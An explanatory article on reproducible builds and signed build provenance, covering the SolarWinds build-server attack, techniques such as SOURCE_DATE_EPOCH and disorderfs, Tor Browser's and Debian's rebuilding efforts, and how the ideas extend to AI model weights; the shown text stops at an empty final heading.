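# Reproducible builds and build provenance, and how far they extend to AI model weights

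## The gap between source code and the program people run

Reproducible builds and build provenance are two ways to check that software comes from the source code its publisher names. Both exist because few people run source code directly. Programmers write source code as human-readable text, and other programs turn it into the file that users download. Anyone who controls that conversion can change what the program does without changing the published source code.

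### From source to binary

A compiler translates source code into a binary, a file of processor instructions that people can read only with great effort. Compiling is one part of a build, which also fetches dependencies (libraries that other people wrote and the program needs), runs scripts, and packs the result into an installer or a package. The file that goes to users is called an artifact. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) treats a build as a transformation with many inputs, including the source, the dependencies, the compiler and its companion tools, the options the developer chose, and the build environment, meaning the operating system, files and settings of the machine that runs the build. A change in any of these can change the bytes of the artifact.

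Some languages have almost no compiling step. Python packages, for example, often contain the source code itself. But a packaging tool still assembles the file, and Cannon (2026) points out in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that a compromised tool could insert malicious code into it.

Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021) observe in *Reproducible Builds* that almost everybody installs open-source software as binaries built by a third party, so the safety expected from letting anyone read the code extends only to the source. An attacker might compromise a binary built from good source code by taking over the servers where a Linux distribution compiles it, breaking into a developer's computer, or coercing an engineer. The developers of Tor, the anonymity network, adopted reproducible builds early because they saw themselves as likely targets. Analysts can look for malware in the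 binary itself, but Lamb and Zacchiroli consider this inefficient when the source is available to read.

### What a signature covers

Publishers already protect their files with two tools. The simpler one is the digest, a short fingerprint that a hash function such as SHA-256 computes from a file. A SHA-256 digest is 256 bits long whatever the size of the file. Changing a single byte of the file gives a completely different digest, and no one has published a way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. Two people can therefore check whether they have the same file by comparing digests.

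A digital signature links a file to its publisher. The publisher signs the file's digest with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. According to the US standards agency NIST (2018), a valid signature shows that nobody has modified the code since it was signed, and it identifies who controlled the code at that time. The signing tool will sign any file it is given, and the signature contains no information about the source code, compiler or machine that produced the file.

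### The SolarWinds build

Attackers exploited this gap at the American company SolarWinds, in an attack that came to light in December 2020. SolarWinds sells Orion, which organizations use to monitor and manage their networks. Officials attribute the attack to hackers affiliated with Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, according to SC Media's *SolarWinds shares more information on cyberattack impact, initial access vector*. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* says the intruders had been in the company's systems for at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested injecting code into Orion builds.

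The tool that later injected the backdoor ran on the build server. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by a security firm involved in the investigation, reconstructs how the tool worked. Every second, it scanned the running processes for MsBuild.exe, the Microsoft program that drives compilation. When it found one, it read that process's memory to check whether Orion was being built. If so, it backed up a single source file, InventoryManager.cs, and replaced it with a backdoored version before the compiler read it. The compiler then ran as usual. When MsBuild.exe exited, the tool restored the original file and deleted the backup.

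The attackers took care not to break the build, since a failure would have led developers to investigate. Their tool checked the source file's digest before replacing it, apparently to make sure the modified version would be compatible. The inserted code also disabled compiler warnings it might have triggered.

Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* places the insertion before the final stages of the build, which include signing, so SolarWinds' own process put a valid signature on the backdoored library. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) dates that signature to March 24, 2020, and traces the file to SolarWinds' update site. A customer who checked the signature would have correctly concluded that the file came from SolarWinds.

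Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version. SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them, because many either never installed the update or ran it on servers without internet access, and network records suggest that few of the remaining servers communicated with the attackers. The US government's count was slightly higher, at roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies, according to SecurityWeek.

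Most of the usual security advice did not help against the SolarWinds attack, as David A. Wheeler explained in the Linux Foundation's *Preventing Supply Chain Attacks like SolarWinds* (2021). Installing only signed software gave no protection, and promptly installing updates delivered the malware. Wheeler was unsure whether a source code review could have caught it. SolarWinds later found that the attackers had never modified its source repository, so even a complete review of the code there would have missed the malware. Wheeler wanted companies to harden their build servers but doubted that this would have been enough. The only strong longer-term countermeasure he knew of was for independent organizations to repeat the build and compare results.

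### What makes a build reproducible

Comparing the results of separate builds only works if honest builds from the same inputs produce the same file. The standard definition comes from Reproducible Builds, a nonprofit project that promotes the practice. Its *Definitions* page calls a build reproducible when anyone who starts from the same source, follows the same instructions and works in the same environment can produce files that match the publisher's specified artifacts in every bit. Let B(s, e, i) be the file built from source s in environment e under instructions i, and let H be the hash function. The build is reproducible if H(B(s, e, i)) is the same for everyone who runs it.

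The source is usually one exact revision from a version-control system. The environment usually covers the dependencies with their version numbers, the configuration flags, and any environment variables that the build reads, such as the language setting. Publishers decide which attributes of the environment count, though the project would like them to keep the list short. The comparison normally excludes build logs and similar by-products. The artifacts themselves must be bitwise identical, so a build fails the test even if they differ only in an embedded date.

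Lamb and Zacchiroli define reproducibility more strictly than the project does. They require every build to produce the same bits in any environment, once people agree on the version of the source and of all its build dependencies. How much the two definitions differ depends on how much of the build machine's state a publisher is willing to record and a stranger is willing to recreate.

A build can be reproducible without anyone having reproduced it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, therefore distinguishes "reproducible" from "verified reproducible," which applies only when two or more independent build platforms are used to corroborate how the file was built. A party that rebuilds the file independently of the publisher is called a rebuilder.

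### Checking by recomputation

Suppose a publisher releases a program and declares the source revision, environment and instructions used to build it. A university, a company and a group of volunteers each repeat the build on their own machines, and each gets a file whose digest begins with 1337. The digest of the publisher's download begins with BAAD. (Lamb and Zacchiroli use these values in a similar example.) What can a user conclude from the mismatch?

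The user should reject the download, as Lamb and Zacchiroli advise, because it differs from what three separate parties built from the declared inputs. The mismatch doesn't establish that anyone attacked the publisher. Random variation is unlikely, since a build that varied from run to run would probably have given the three rebuilders different digests. But a systematic difference is quite possible. The publisher may have used a newer compiler than the one listed, or built from a revision one commit later. Or the rebuilders may all have worked in a directory called /build while the publisher worked in a home directory, and the compiler wrote the path into the binary. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from an industry security foundation, calls this kind of deviation suspect and worthy of scrutiny, which seems about right. Someone now has to compare the two files to find where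 they differ.

A match would have been much stronger evidence than this mismatch, because files can differ for many harmless reasons, but two different files practically never share a SHA-256 digest. If the publisher's digest had matched the one beginning with 1337, an attacker would have needed to corrupt all four builds in the same way.

Rebuilders may also report different digests. Lamb and Zacchiroli suggest that users might then trust the digest that more than half of them report, so an attacker would have to take over at least half of the community. This protection assumes that rebuilders fail independently. SLSA's documentation describes a case in which they all run the same pipeline software, so one flaw in it exposes them all. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) describes how rebuilders that share a compromised build tool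 will reproduce its implant bit for bit. Even if every rebuild matches, the source itself may be unsafe to run.

Rebuilding Orion from source on an uninfected machine would probably have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, because the repository still held the clean InventoryManager.cs and the resulting library would have differed from the signed one. But this check required access to the source, and Orion is closed-source software. The build would also have needed to be deterministic, and SolarWinds' *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* records that the company later changed its compilation processes across its entire product line to achieve this. SolarWinds now builds in three separate environments with separate credentials and compares the results, so an intruder must subvert several systems at once, though customers still have to trust the company's account of the comparison.

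Rebuilding a program to check it is demanding even when the source is public. It requires the full set of build tools, a deterministic environment, and about as much computing power as the original build took (Ron and Monperrus, 2026, *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*). A rebuilder also has to know what the inputs were, and often nobody recorded them. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild packages from four large public registries (npm, PyPI, Crates.io and RubyGems) using only information that the registries expose or link to. Depending on the registry, between 53 and 87 percent of completed rebuilds matched, counting as matches those that differed only in packaging metadata or other non-executable content. The biggest obstacle was working out which revision of the source a package came from.

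### Checking by testimony

The alternative is to build once and keep a signed record. The system that performs the build writes a statement of the artifact's provenance, meaning where, when, how and from what inputs it made the file, and signs it together with the file's digest. Such a signed statement is called an attestation. A user checks the signature, confirms that the digest matches that of the download, and confirms that the source and builder are the expected ones. Nobody has to repeat the build, so it doesn't have to be deterministic, and the user doesn't need the inputs or the computing power to run it.

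Signed build provenance goes further than ordinary code signing because the signer also vouches for the link between the file and its inputs. The user still depends on the signer being honest and uncompromised. Arko and Asad, whose company develops a competing approach, object that ordinary build records "prove only that some system made a statement." The SolarWinds case supports their objection. If the Orion build server had signed its own provenance in 2020, the record could have named the right repository, the right revision and the digest of the backdoored library, with a valid signature.

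Defenders of testimony reply that everyone has to trust some platform. SLSA's principle is to choose a small number of build platforms, have experts examine and harden them, and then automatically verify the many artifacts they produce, so that the expert work doesn't grow with the number of files. Arko and Asad would remove the need to trust the platform's operator by running the build in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can sign a report of the code it runs. Users must then trust the chip maker instead, and the threat model excludes invasive physical attacks on the machine. Ron and Monperrus avoid both the rebuild and the special hardware by running the compiler inside a system that produces a mathematical proof of correct execution, which anyone can check in less time than a rebuild would take. Their method is still experimental, having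 worked with a small teaching compiler on 200 synthetic programs and 52 source files from two cryptography libraries.

How far users should settle for attestation depends largely on how much software can be made reproducible, which people in the field have disputed. In a 2023 mailing-list exchange, Brian Behlendorf granted that attestation is not proof but thought reproducible builds looked as distant as they had 20 years earlier. Courtès (2023), in *Attestation, reproducible builds, and bootstrapping*, replied that the GNU Guix distribution had already reached a measured 85 percent reproducibility across 22,000 packages, and that verification by rebuilding gives much stronger guarantees. Courtès had the stronger argument for distributions like Guix, which describe and control their own builds. For registries where each maintainer uploads a finished file, the results of Solarin and colleagues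 suggest that Behlendorf's pessimism had some basis. Attestation and reproducible builds can also be used together. SolarWinds now signs a record of every build step as well as building in parallel, and Arko and Asad rely on a reproducible build to show users which code their protected environment should be running.

### Model weights as a build output

The same question arises for AI models, where the artifact is mostly a file of numbers called weights, which determine how the model behaves. *Wasted large language models* (2026) describes a model as a set of numbers that a computer multiplies and adds to turn an input into an output, unlike ordinary code, which somebody writes out as explicit instructions. A training run is one execution of the program that adjusts the weights step by step to fit a body of data. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, often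 with the internal state of the optimizer, the part of the program that makes the adjustments. A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing model's weights further. Training is a kind of build, whose inputs are code, data, settings (such as the size of each adjustment) and hardware, and whose output has a digest like any other file. Developers who lose the build log of a compiled program can in principle run the build again and get a new one. But training is nondeterministic, meaning that runs with the same declared inputs can vary, and *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) argues that this leaves the original record as the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint came to be.

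## Making a build produce identical output every time

A compiler usually produces identical output from identical input. When two builds of the same source differ, it is usually because the build also read an undeclared input, such as the clock, the order in which the disk lists files, the machine's name or a random number. To make a build reproducible, developers find each of these inputs and then fix its value, keep it out of the output, or publish it so that others can use the same value.

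### An archive of two files

Packing two files into an archive is enough to cause the problem. Suppose an archive format stores each file as three digits: its name, the day of the month the build wrote it, and its contents. File 1 contains a 5 and file 2 contains a 7. Our toy digest is the remainder when the whole archive, read as one number, is divided by 97.

| Build | Archive | Digest |
|---|---|---|
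| On the 8th | 185287 | 17 |
| On the 9th | 195297 | 36 |
| On the 9th, on a machine that lists file 2 first | 297195 | 84 |
| Any day, any machine, after the fix | 135237 | 19 |

The first three builds have three different digests, even though the contents of the two files never change. Sorting the files by name and recording the day the source last changed, here the 3rd, instead of the day of the build makes the digests match. Both changes are necessary. If only the date were fixed, a machine that lists file 2 first would still produce 237135, with a digest of 67.

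### Timestamps and SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH

Compilers, packaging tools and documentation generators often write the current date into their output. One remedy is to give the build a false clock. The library libfaketime does this by intercepting programs' requests for the time, but it doesn't catch everything. When Tor's developers relied on it in 2013, Firefox's build still wrote varying milliseconds into some libraries.

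A cleaner remedy is to have the tools use an agreed date. Reproducible Builds (2015) published a specification for this, built around an environment variable called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH. It works in four steps:

1. The packager takes a date from the source, typically that of the last changelog entry or commit, and converts it to seconds since the start of 1970 in UTC. A package last changed at midnight UTC on September 1, 2015 gets the value 1441065600.
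2. The build system stores this number in SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, and every program that it starts inherits the variable.
3. A tool that is about to write the date looks for the variable first, and reads the clock only if the variable is missing. In Python this takes one expression: `int(os.environ.get('SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH', time.time()))`.
4. The tool formats the date in UTC, so that builders in Tokyo and Lisbon write the same text.

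A rebuilder who has the source can work out the same SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH value without knowing when the original build ran. A 2017 revision of the specification added clamping, in which the tool replaces any file modification time later than SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH with that value and leaves earlier times unchanged. Files that the build has just created therefore get the agreed date, while older files keep their existing dates.

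With the variable set, a single command makes a stable archive of a directory with GNU tar, the standard Linux archiving program:

```
tar --format=ustar --sort=name --mtime="@$SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH" \
    --owner=0 --group=0 --numeric-owner --mode=u=rwX,go=rX \
    -cf release.tar files/
```

The options after the date replace the builder's user name and file permissions with fixed values, since tar records those as well.

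SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH works only with tools that support it. In April 2026 Manuel Jacob was still patching binutils, the GNU collection that includes the linker, to apply the variable to the headers of static libraries, according to that month's report from Reproducible Builds (2026). Some libraries need a separate setting. Reproducible Builds' *Rust*, a guide to that programming language, gives the example of rust-embed, which packs extra files such as web pages into a program. It also records when each file was last modified unless developers turn on an option to stop it.

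### File order, and how disorderfs exposes it

Filesystems return a directory's file names in no guaranteed order, so the order can differ between two disks holding the same files. Sorting the list fixes this only if every build uses the same sorting rules, which depend on the locale, the setting for language and region. Many locales place "b" before "Z", while the C locale compares byte values and puts all capital letters first. Build scripts therefore set the variable LC_ALL to C before sorting, and usually set the time zone to UTC in the same place.

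Order can also vary inside a program. Some languages deliberately randomize the order in which a program reads the entries in a hash table. Reproducible Builds' *docs/stable-outputs* warns that a Rust build script that loops over such a table may write its output in a different order each time. Developers can sort the entries first or use a data structure that keeps them in order. Python programmers can instead fix the random seed with an environment variable.

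Ordering faults are easy to miss because a developer who builds twice on the same disk will generally get the same directory listing both times, and so matching digests. The mismatch appears later, when someone else builds on another disk. The Reproducible Builds project maintains disorderfs, a tool that exposes the fault earlier. The developer mounts it over the source directory, where it lets programs read the real files but changes the order in which they are listed. The developer then builds once normally and once through disorderfs, and compares the results.

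disorderfs can either shuffle or reverse a listing. For small directories reversal is the better test, because shuffling two files leaves them in their original order half the time. It can also sort the listings, which stabilizes a build whose code the developer can't repair, but then every rebuilder has to use disorderfs too.

The same method works for the other causes. Testers change the clock, time zone, host name, build path and number of processors between two builds and check whether the output changes. If it doesn't, that is evidence only about the factors they varied.

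### Names, paths and permissions

Compilers often record the path of each source file so that a debugger can find it later. Builders can agree to work in the same directory, which makes the path part of the declared environment, or they can tell the compiler to substitute a neutral path. GCC and Clang, two widely used compilers, do this with the -ffile-prefix-map option. Host names and user names usually have no purpose in the output, so developers patch out the code that writes them.

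File permissions vary because of the umask, a setting that controls who may read or change the files a user creates. One builder's files may be writable by a whole group and another's only by their owner, and archives record these permissions. Setting the umask at the start of the build script usually fixes this.

### Random identifiers and parallel jobs

Some tools use random values on purpose. For example, when GCC optimizes across several source files, it writes random identifiers into its intermediate files to keep names from clashing. Its -frandom-seed option derives the identifiers from a given string instead, and the Reproducible Builds project suggests passing the file name, which differs between files but not between builds. More generally, a tool that needs random-looking values can seed a pseudorandom generator with a number stored with the source.

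Parallelism can make a build's output vary even when no random numbers are involved. A build may compile dozens of files at once, and the order in which the jobs finish depends on how busy the machine is. If the linker receives the results in that order, the program's layout will vary between builds. The jobs can still run in parallel as long as the build sorts their results before combining them. Some tools also divide the work according to the number of processors, so builders who use them have to fix that number too.

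### Performance profiles

Profile-guided optimization is harder to deal with, because the input that varies, a profile of the running program, makes the program faster. The developer compiles the program once, runs it on typical tasks, and records which parts run most often and take the most time. The compiler then uses this profile to produce a faster version. A browser's profile, for example, depends on the speed of the machine and the web pages it loaded, so a second run rarely produces the same profile.

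Developers can give up profile-guided optimization, or record one profile and publish it with the source. With a published profile, anyone can repeat the final compilation, but nobody can regenerate the profile to check it.

### Throwaway signing keys

Some builds generate a signing key, sign part of their output with it and then delete the private half, so nobody can produce the same signature again, including the person who ran the build. The Linux kernel has this problem with its modules, pieces such as device drivers that it loads while running. Thomas Weißschuh, whose proposal was reported in March by Reproducible Builds (2026), explained that a new key for each build makes the output vary, while a permanent secret key prevents outsiders from repeating the build. He proposed checking modules by their digests instead, which requires no key. Another kernel developer, Eric Biggers, thought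 Weißschuh had undersold the idea, since checking digests also needs far less code than checking signatures.

Removing a key sometimes inconveniences users. In April 2026 the Linux distribution Arch released a reproducible image for Docker, a system for running software in containers. Its developers had to remove the package manager's keys, so users can't install packages until they set up new ones. Arch therefore published the image under a separate label.

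### Why Tor wanted identical builds

The developers of Tor Browser, a modified Firefox that sends its traffic through the Tor anonymity network, had to deal with nearly all of these causes at once. Tor Project slides from 2014 list only Bitcoin and Tor Browser as projects with deterministic builds in practice. Mike Perry spent more than two months full time developing Tor Browser's build system.

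Perry explained the need for deterministic builds in the Tor Project's *Deterministic Builds Part One* (August 2013). Governments were stockpiling undisclosed software flaws and the means to exploit them, and the malware Stuxnet and Flame had shown that such attacks could reach computers with no network connection, so keeping the build machine offline was not enough. Many companies could not fully isolate it anyway. For example, the makers of the major Windows browsers regularly copied profiles derived from untrusted websites onto their build machines for profile-guided optimization. Large programs also had too many dependencies for monitoring to protect them all. Perry concluded that nobody could any longer keep a signing key or even an offline build machine safe from the kind of attacker that Tor faced.

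Perry's answer was to stop depending on any one machine or key. If everyone can produce the same file, anyone can download the source anonymously through Tor, rebuild the browser, and report a difference under a pseudonym. To hide a backdoor, an attacker would have to compromise all of these people's computers without knowing who they are.

One commenter objected that an attacker doesn't need to compromise the build system if the browser itself has exploitable flaws. Someone replied that an exploit has to fit the victim's browser version, operating system and security settings, whereas a corrupted build reaches every user in one automatic update. That seems right, though an attacker who wants to target only a few people might still prefer the exploit. The SolarWinds attack later followed the pattern Perry had predicted. Perry's claim that no build machine can be kept safe is too broad to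 prove, but the case for rebuilding needs only the weaker claim that users can't tell whether someone has compromised a particular machine.

### Building Tor Browser in Gitian

The Tor Project's *Deterministic Builds Part Two*, which Perry published that October, explains how the system worked. The system was based on Gitian, a tool that Bitcoin's developers had written to run builds inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The developer writes a file called a descriptor that specifies a version of Ubuntu Linux, the processor type, the source code to fetch, and a script to run. Gitian creates a fresh, matching Ubuntu system and runs the script in it. Every builder therefore has the same host name, build path, system description, compiler version and clock setting, however their own computer is set up.

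Gitian could build only on and for Ubuntu, so Tor compiled the Windows and macOS versions from Linux as well. Each platform had three stages, with one descriptor per stage:

1. Build Tor itself and the libraries it depends on: OpenSSL for encryption, libevent for handling network events, and zlib for compression.
2. Build Firefox.
3. Combine the results with browser add-ons and translations to make the packages that users download.

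The virtual machine did not remove every difference, so Perry had to patch Firefox and some of the supporting tools. Python scripts in Firefox's build packed files in the order the disk listed them, so Perry sorted the lists and set the locale to C. Perry also patched the code where Firefox recorded the host name, mainly for its about:buildconfig page, and set the milliseconds that libfaketime had missed to zero. On some builds, setting a fixed umask had no effect on the permissions inside zip and tar files, so Perry wrote small wrapper scripts around both archiving programs.

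Firefox's build also signed its cryptographic libraries with a key that it generated and then discarded. FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic software, requires these signatures. Perry removed the signature files from the release. In Perry's view, they added little security, since an attacker who controls a running computer has many other ways to intercept the cryptography.

On Windows, three bytes of the binary varied at random, and Perry could not find out why. The build script overwrote them with fixed values and recalculated the checksum in the file's header. A reader suggested the bytes might be the timestamp that Windows programs carry in that header. The reply linked to two bug reports with other theories and an apparent fix. Overwriting the bytes makes the digests match, but it is uncomfortable for a security project because the developers were changing a program without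 knowing what those bytes did.

Gitian builds also failed intermittently, though restarting them often helped. Some people who tried the system said it was not even close to deterministic, and Perry accepted that "reproducible" was the better word. A build that sometimes crashes can still be reproducible if every completed run gives the same file.

### One checksum file, several signers

At the end, the build script wrote the digest of every package to a file called sha256sums.txt. Each builder signed this file with their own key. A thief who stole one key could forge only that builder's signature, and a user who checked several signatures would notice that the others were missing or did not match.

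Few users were likely to do this. The signing program GPG could not check several separate signatures on one file, so users had to rename the signature files by hand and check them one at a time. Perry hoped to automate this with a small installer.

The signers also shared some points of failure. All of them used Ubuntu's compilers and packages, which Perry considered substantially weaker than Tor's own process, and the macOS compiler came precompiled from one outside developer, Ray Donnelly. Perry planned to compile these tools from source and then repeat the builds on several Linux distributions. The long-term aim was diverse double-compiling, which checks a compiler using a second, unrelated one.

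### Tor Browser's builds today

The Tor Project replaced Gitian with a tool called rbm in Tor Browser 7.5 (*Tor Browser 7.5 is released*). During the transition, boklm compared builds from three machines (*Getting rbm-based Tor Browser builds reproductible for all platforms*). The macOS packages matched on all three, but the Windows packages differed slightly in one program, tor.exe.

Tor Browser's current build system runs its builds in containers, which isolate a build from the rest of the machine without simulating a whole computer. According to Tor Project's *Tor Browser Build*, the builder can have the system sign the list of digests automatically. That list covers the packages before the developers embed the signatures that Windows and other systems expect, so a rebuilder has to remove those signatures from the published download before comparing its digest with the list.

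Reproducibility still takes regular repair work, especially on Android. Android apps can include a baseline profile, a list of code that the phone should compile in advance so that the app starts faster. The Tor Project bug report *Non-deterministic generation of baseline.profm file in Android apks* had already proposed sorting one of these files to make builds match. In November 2025 the profiles differed between builds again, and Pier Angelo Vendrame (2025) removed them from Tor Browser 15.0.2 as a workaround. The developers built that release a second time, but the profiles may not have been the only reason, because the second build also included an update to Tor.

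The next month, a reproducibility failure did force the developers to rebuild the test version 16.0a1. The first build "had Android reproducibility problems," Vendrame (2025) wrote in the change record. It had used a directory with a random name, and the path ended up in buildconfig.html, the same information page that had exposed host names in 2013. Vendrame moved the file concerned to a fixed location.

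The Android build script also contains the fix from the two-file example. It unpacks the app, gives every file the same modification time, sorts the file names, and packs the files again in that order. The date is set by hand in the project's configuration, with a reminder that it must be in the past. With clamping, a future date would have no effect, because every file would be older than the limit and keep its real modification time.

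Outsiders may make little use of reproducible builds. Tor Project's *Document how to verify reproducibility of build of a mullvad/tor browser release* suggests that many users may not know the builds are reproducible or how to repeat one. It proposes that each release come with a short text file giving the exact source revision, the command to run and the expected digests.

### The dispute over random seeds in Rust

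Most of the causes above are accidents, and hardly anyone objects to removing them. But in 2026 the Reproducible Builds developer kpcyrd challenged a case where programmers had deliberately put random bytes into binaries as a security measure.

The measure protects hash tables. A hash table stores each key in a slot computed from the key, using a function much faster and weaker than SHA-256. If attackers can predict the slots, they can send a server many keys that all land in the same one. The server then has to compare each new key with all the earlier ones, which takes about five billion comparisons for 100,000 keys. Attackers can therefore stall the server with a modest amount of traffic, which is a denial-of-service attack. The usual defence is to mix a secret random number, the seed, into the computation so that outsiders can't predict the slots.

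A program normally gets a seed from the operating system each time it starts, but some small devices have no source of randomness. For these, the Rust library aHash offers an option called compile-time-rng, which picks the seed during the build and stores it in the binary (docs.rs, *ahash 0.8.12*). The option uses another library, const-random, to generate a new value at every rebuild.

In March 2026 kpcyrd reported the problem to Debian and to the developers of the code, and in April opened a ticket with RustSec, which tracks security problems in Rust libraries. Addison (2026), in *2026-04*, corrected the wording of kpcyrd's argument for the project's monthly report. In that version, kpcyrd argues that most users get these programs as prebuilt binaries from package managers. The binaries are public, so the seeds inside them are too. An attacker can download the same package as the victim,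 extract the seed and prepare the colliding keys. Users therefore lose the ability to verify the build, even though the seed isn't secret.

A Debian reviewer, Whitton (2020), had already asked in *Comments regarding rust-const-random_0.1.8-1_amd64.changes* whether the library made reproducible builds impossible. The fullest complaint was cbeck88's *Please reconsider the strategy in RandomState for getting a hashing key*. cbeck88 had spent several days finding out why a program for SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment, came out differently each time it was built. Without a repeatable build, users had nothing to compare with the digest that SGX reported. cbeck88 also cited Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Storing the key in the program violates this rule, since many engineers and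 contractors handle even a private company's binaries. cbeck88 wanted aHash to take its seed from the operating system and, where that is impossible, to make programmers supply their own keys.

The library's documentation defends the option with reasons, while acknowledging that it makes binaries non-deterministic. It promises protection only if "the compiled binary is not public," in the copy kept by Ecosyste.ms. The alternative on a device without randomness may well be worse. With both random sources switched off, aHash uses constant keys, according to lib.rs' *Cargo Features*, and anyone can read them in its source code. Comments in codebrowser.dev's *random state.rs* call this the weakest choice, because it then depends on the unpredictability of memory addresses, and recommend the compile-time seed wherever a program can't get randomness while running. A seed that changes with each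 build also forces attackers to prepare separate keys for every build.

aHash now takes its seed from the operating system by default, as cbeck88 had asked, and the compile-time seed has no effect while that default is on. What remains in dispute is the fallback. For software that a distribution ships to the public, kpcyrd has the better argument, because preparing one set of keys for a popular package is little work for an attacker. The defence holds up better for firmware that never leaves a company's own devices, where few outsiders can obtain the binary.

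Builders can also avoid the problem without waiting for a decision by setting a variable called CONST_RANDOM_SEED. The library then derives its values from that seed, and according to docs.rs' *const-random 0.1.18*, the same seed and code should give identical output. The publisher has to disclose the seed to rebuilders, but for a public binary this reveals nothing that an attacker could not already extract.

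## Rebuilding what a distribution ships

Tor Browser is a single program whose developers control every step of its build, whereas a Linux distribution compiles tens of thousands of programs that other people wrote. Debian, a volunteer-run distribution with more than 30,000 packages, began working on reproducibility in 2013. Since the second half of 2024, a public service has been trying to rebuild the exact files on Debian's download servers.

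### One package, from upload to result

The package black, which tidies the layout of Python code, makes a convenient example because Lamb and Zacchiroli print part of the record from one of its older builds. The rebuilding tools are today's, as listed in Levsen's *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (2026), a talk by a Debian developer who has worked on reproducible builds since 2014. A package like black goes through these steps:

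1. A maintainer uploads the source package, which contains the original code, Debian's build instructions, and a short file listing their digests.
2. One of Debian's official build servers, known as buildds, compiles the source. For black this gives two binary packages, one with the program and one with its documentation.
3. The buildd also writes a .buildinfo file. This lists the digests of both binary packages and the exact version of everything the build depended on, such as 4:10.2.0-1 for the compiler package gcc and 3.8.2-3 for python3.
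4. A program called rebuilderd finds the new package and starts a rebuild. One of its helpers, debrebuild, reads the .buildinfo file. Another, debootsnap, fetches the listed versions from Debian's snapshot archive, which keeps old packages.
5. A tool called mmdebstrap assembles those old versions into a small Debian system, and sbuild compiles black inside it, separated from the rest of the machine.
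6. rebuilderd compares its packages with the ones on Debian's download server and publishes the result, good or bad, on the website reproduce.debian.net.

The snapshot archive makes this possible, because Debian's current versions of Python and GCC soon move past the ones in the .buildinfo file.

When the packages differ, the developers compare them with diffoscope, a tool from the Reproducible Builds project. It unpacks nested archives and translates binary formats into readable text, so a developer can see, for example, that a date changed inside one documentation file. Comparing digests would show only that the packages differ. The check starts from the source package that the maintainer uploaded, so it doesn't test whether that package is sound. Giraud (2026) reports a new Debian service for that, called debaudit.

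Users can look up the results for their own computers with a program called debian-repro-status. In Levsen's example, 60 of the 2,268 packages installed on the system had not been reproduced, so the program rated it 97.35 percent reproducible. In June 2026 kpcyrd, who wrote both this program and rebuilderd, noticed that every package in Debian's basic container image for its development branch was now reproducible, according to that month's report from Reproducible Builds (2026).

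### Two tests that answer different questions

Debian packages also go through an older test at tests.reproducible-builds.org, which has been running since 2015. It builds each source package twice and varies more than 30 settings between the builds, for instance by setting the second build's clock 18 months ahead.

The older test is good at finding faults, including some that have little to do with security. Lamb and Zacchiroli describe programs that stopped building when the clock was set to a future date, because they contained security certificates with an expiry date. Another fault, in the documentation generator Doxygen, produced links to a temporary directory on the build machine, which didn't work on other computers.

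But the older test can't show whether Debian's build servers have been compromised. Suppose an intruder takes over a buildd and adds a backdoor to black while compiling it, as the SolarWinds attackers did with Orion. The older test builds the clean source twice on its own machines, gets two identical clean files, and correctly reports that black is reproducible. It never checks the backdoored package that users are downloading.

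reproduce.debian.net rebuilds from the same clean source but compares the result with the published package, and in this case the two would differ. Reproducible Builds (2026) says in its May report that this distinction sounds small but is essential, because the technique can reveal a compromised build system only by rebuilding the official files.

A test that builds its own copies can also end up building them differently from the distribution. For a time, the older service compiled GCC and its companion tools without profile-guided optimization, which made the packages look more reproducible than they were. Vagrant Cascadian, another of the project's developers, therefore turned the optimization back on in May 2026.

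### Debian's progress since 2013

Reproducible builds are older than Debian's effort. In the 1990s Cygnus, a company that sold support for free software, made the GNU compiler and several related tools fully reproducible. Hardly anyone outside the company knew about this until a 2017 mailing list message, according to Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2025), in *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*. Debian developers raised the idea on their own mailing list in 2000 and again in 2007, but many people thought it couldn't be done for a whole distribution.

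Bitcoin's developers showed in 2011 that a single program could be built reproducibly, and Tor's followed in 2013. That year Jérémy Bobbio, known as Lunar, organized a discussion at Debian's annual conference. The participants identified timestamps, build paths and language settings as common causes of differences between builds, and decided to track their progress on a web page. Debian's developers designed the .buildinfo file in 2014 and started continuous testing in 2015. In 2017 Debian's policy began to say that packages "should" build reproducibly, but did not require it.

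Levsen gives these results from the older test for four Debian releases:

| Release | Year of release | Reproducible packages | Unreproducible packages | Share reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stretch | 2017 | 23,040 | 1,514 | 93.2% |
| buster | 2019 | 26,653 | 1,405 | 93.9% |
| bullseye | 2021 | 29,698 | 761 | 96.2% |
| bookworm | 2023 | 33,240 | 670 | 96.9% |

The share is slightly lower than the two counts would give, probably because some packages failed to build at all. It also varies with the test date. Drexel and colleagues recorded 95.2 percent for bookworm in November 2023.

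The number of reproducible packages rose by 44 percent in six years, but because Debian was also growing, their share rose by less than four percentage points. By May 2026 the developers had fixed 4,347 bugs related to reproducibility, mostly by getting the original authors to accept a change, and had another 262 patches waiting.

The last few percent are harder, mainly because some packages no longer have a maintainer and a few developers refuse to make their software reproducible. Drexel and colleagues argued that a large distribution would reach 100 percent only by deciding not to package such software, and warned that this decision would be controversial and might lead to breakaway distributions. Levsen agrees that reaching 100 percent is "a political decision and nothing technical."

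### The rule of May 2026

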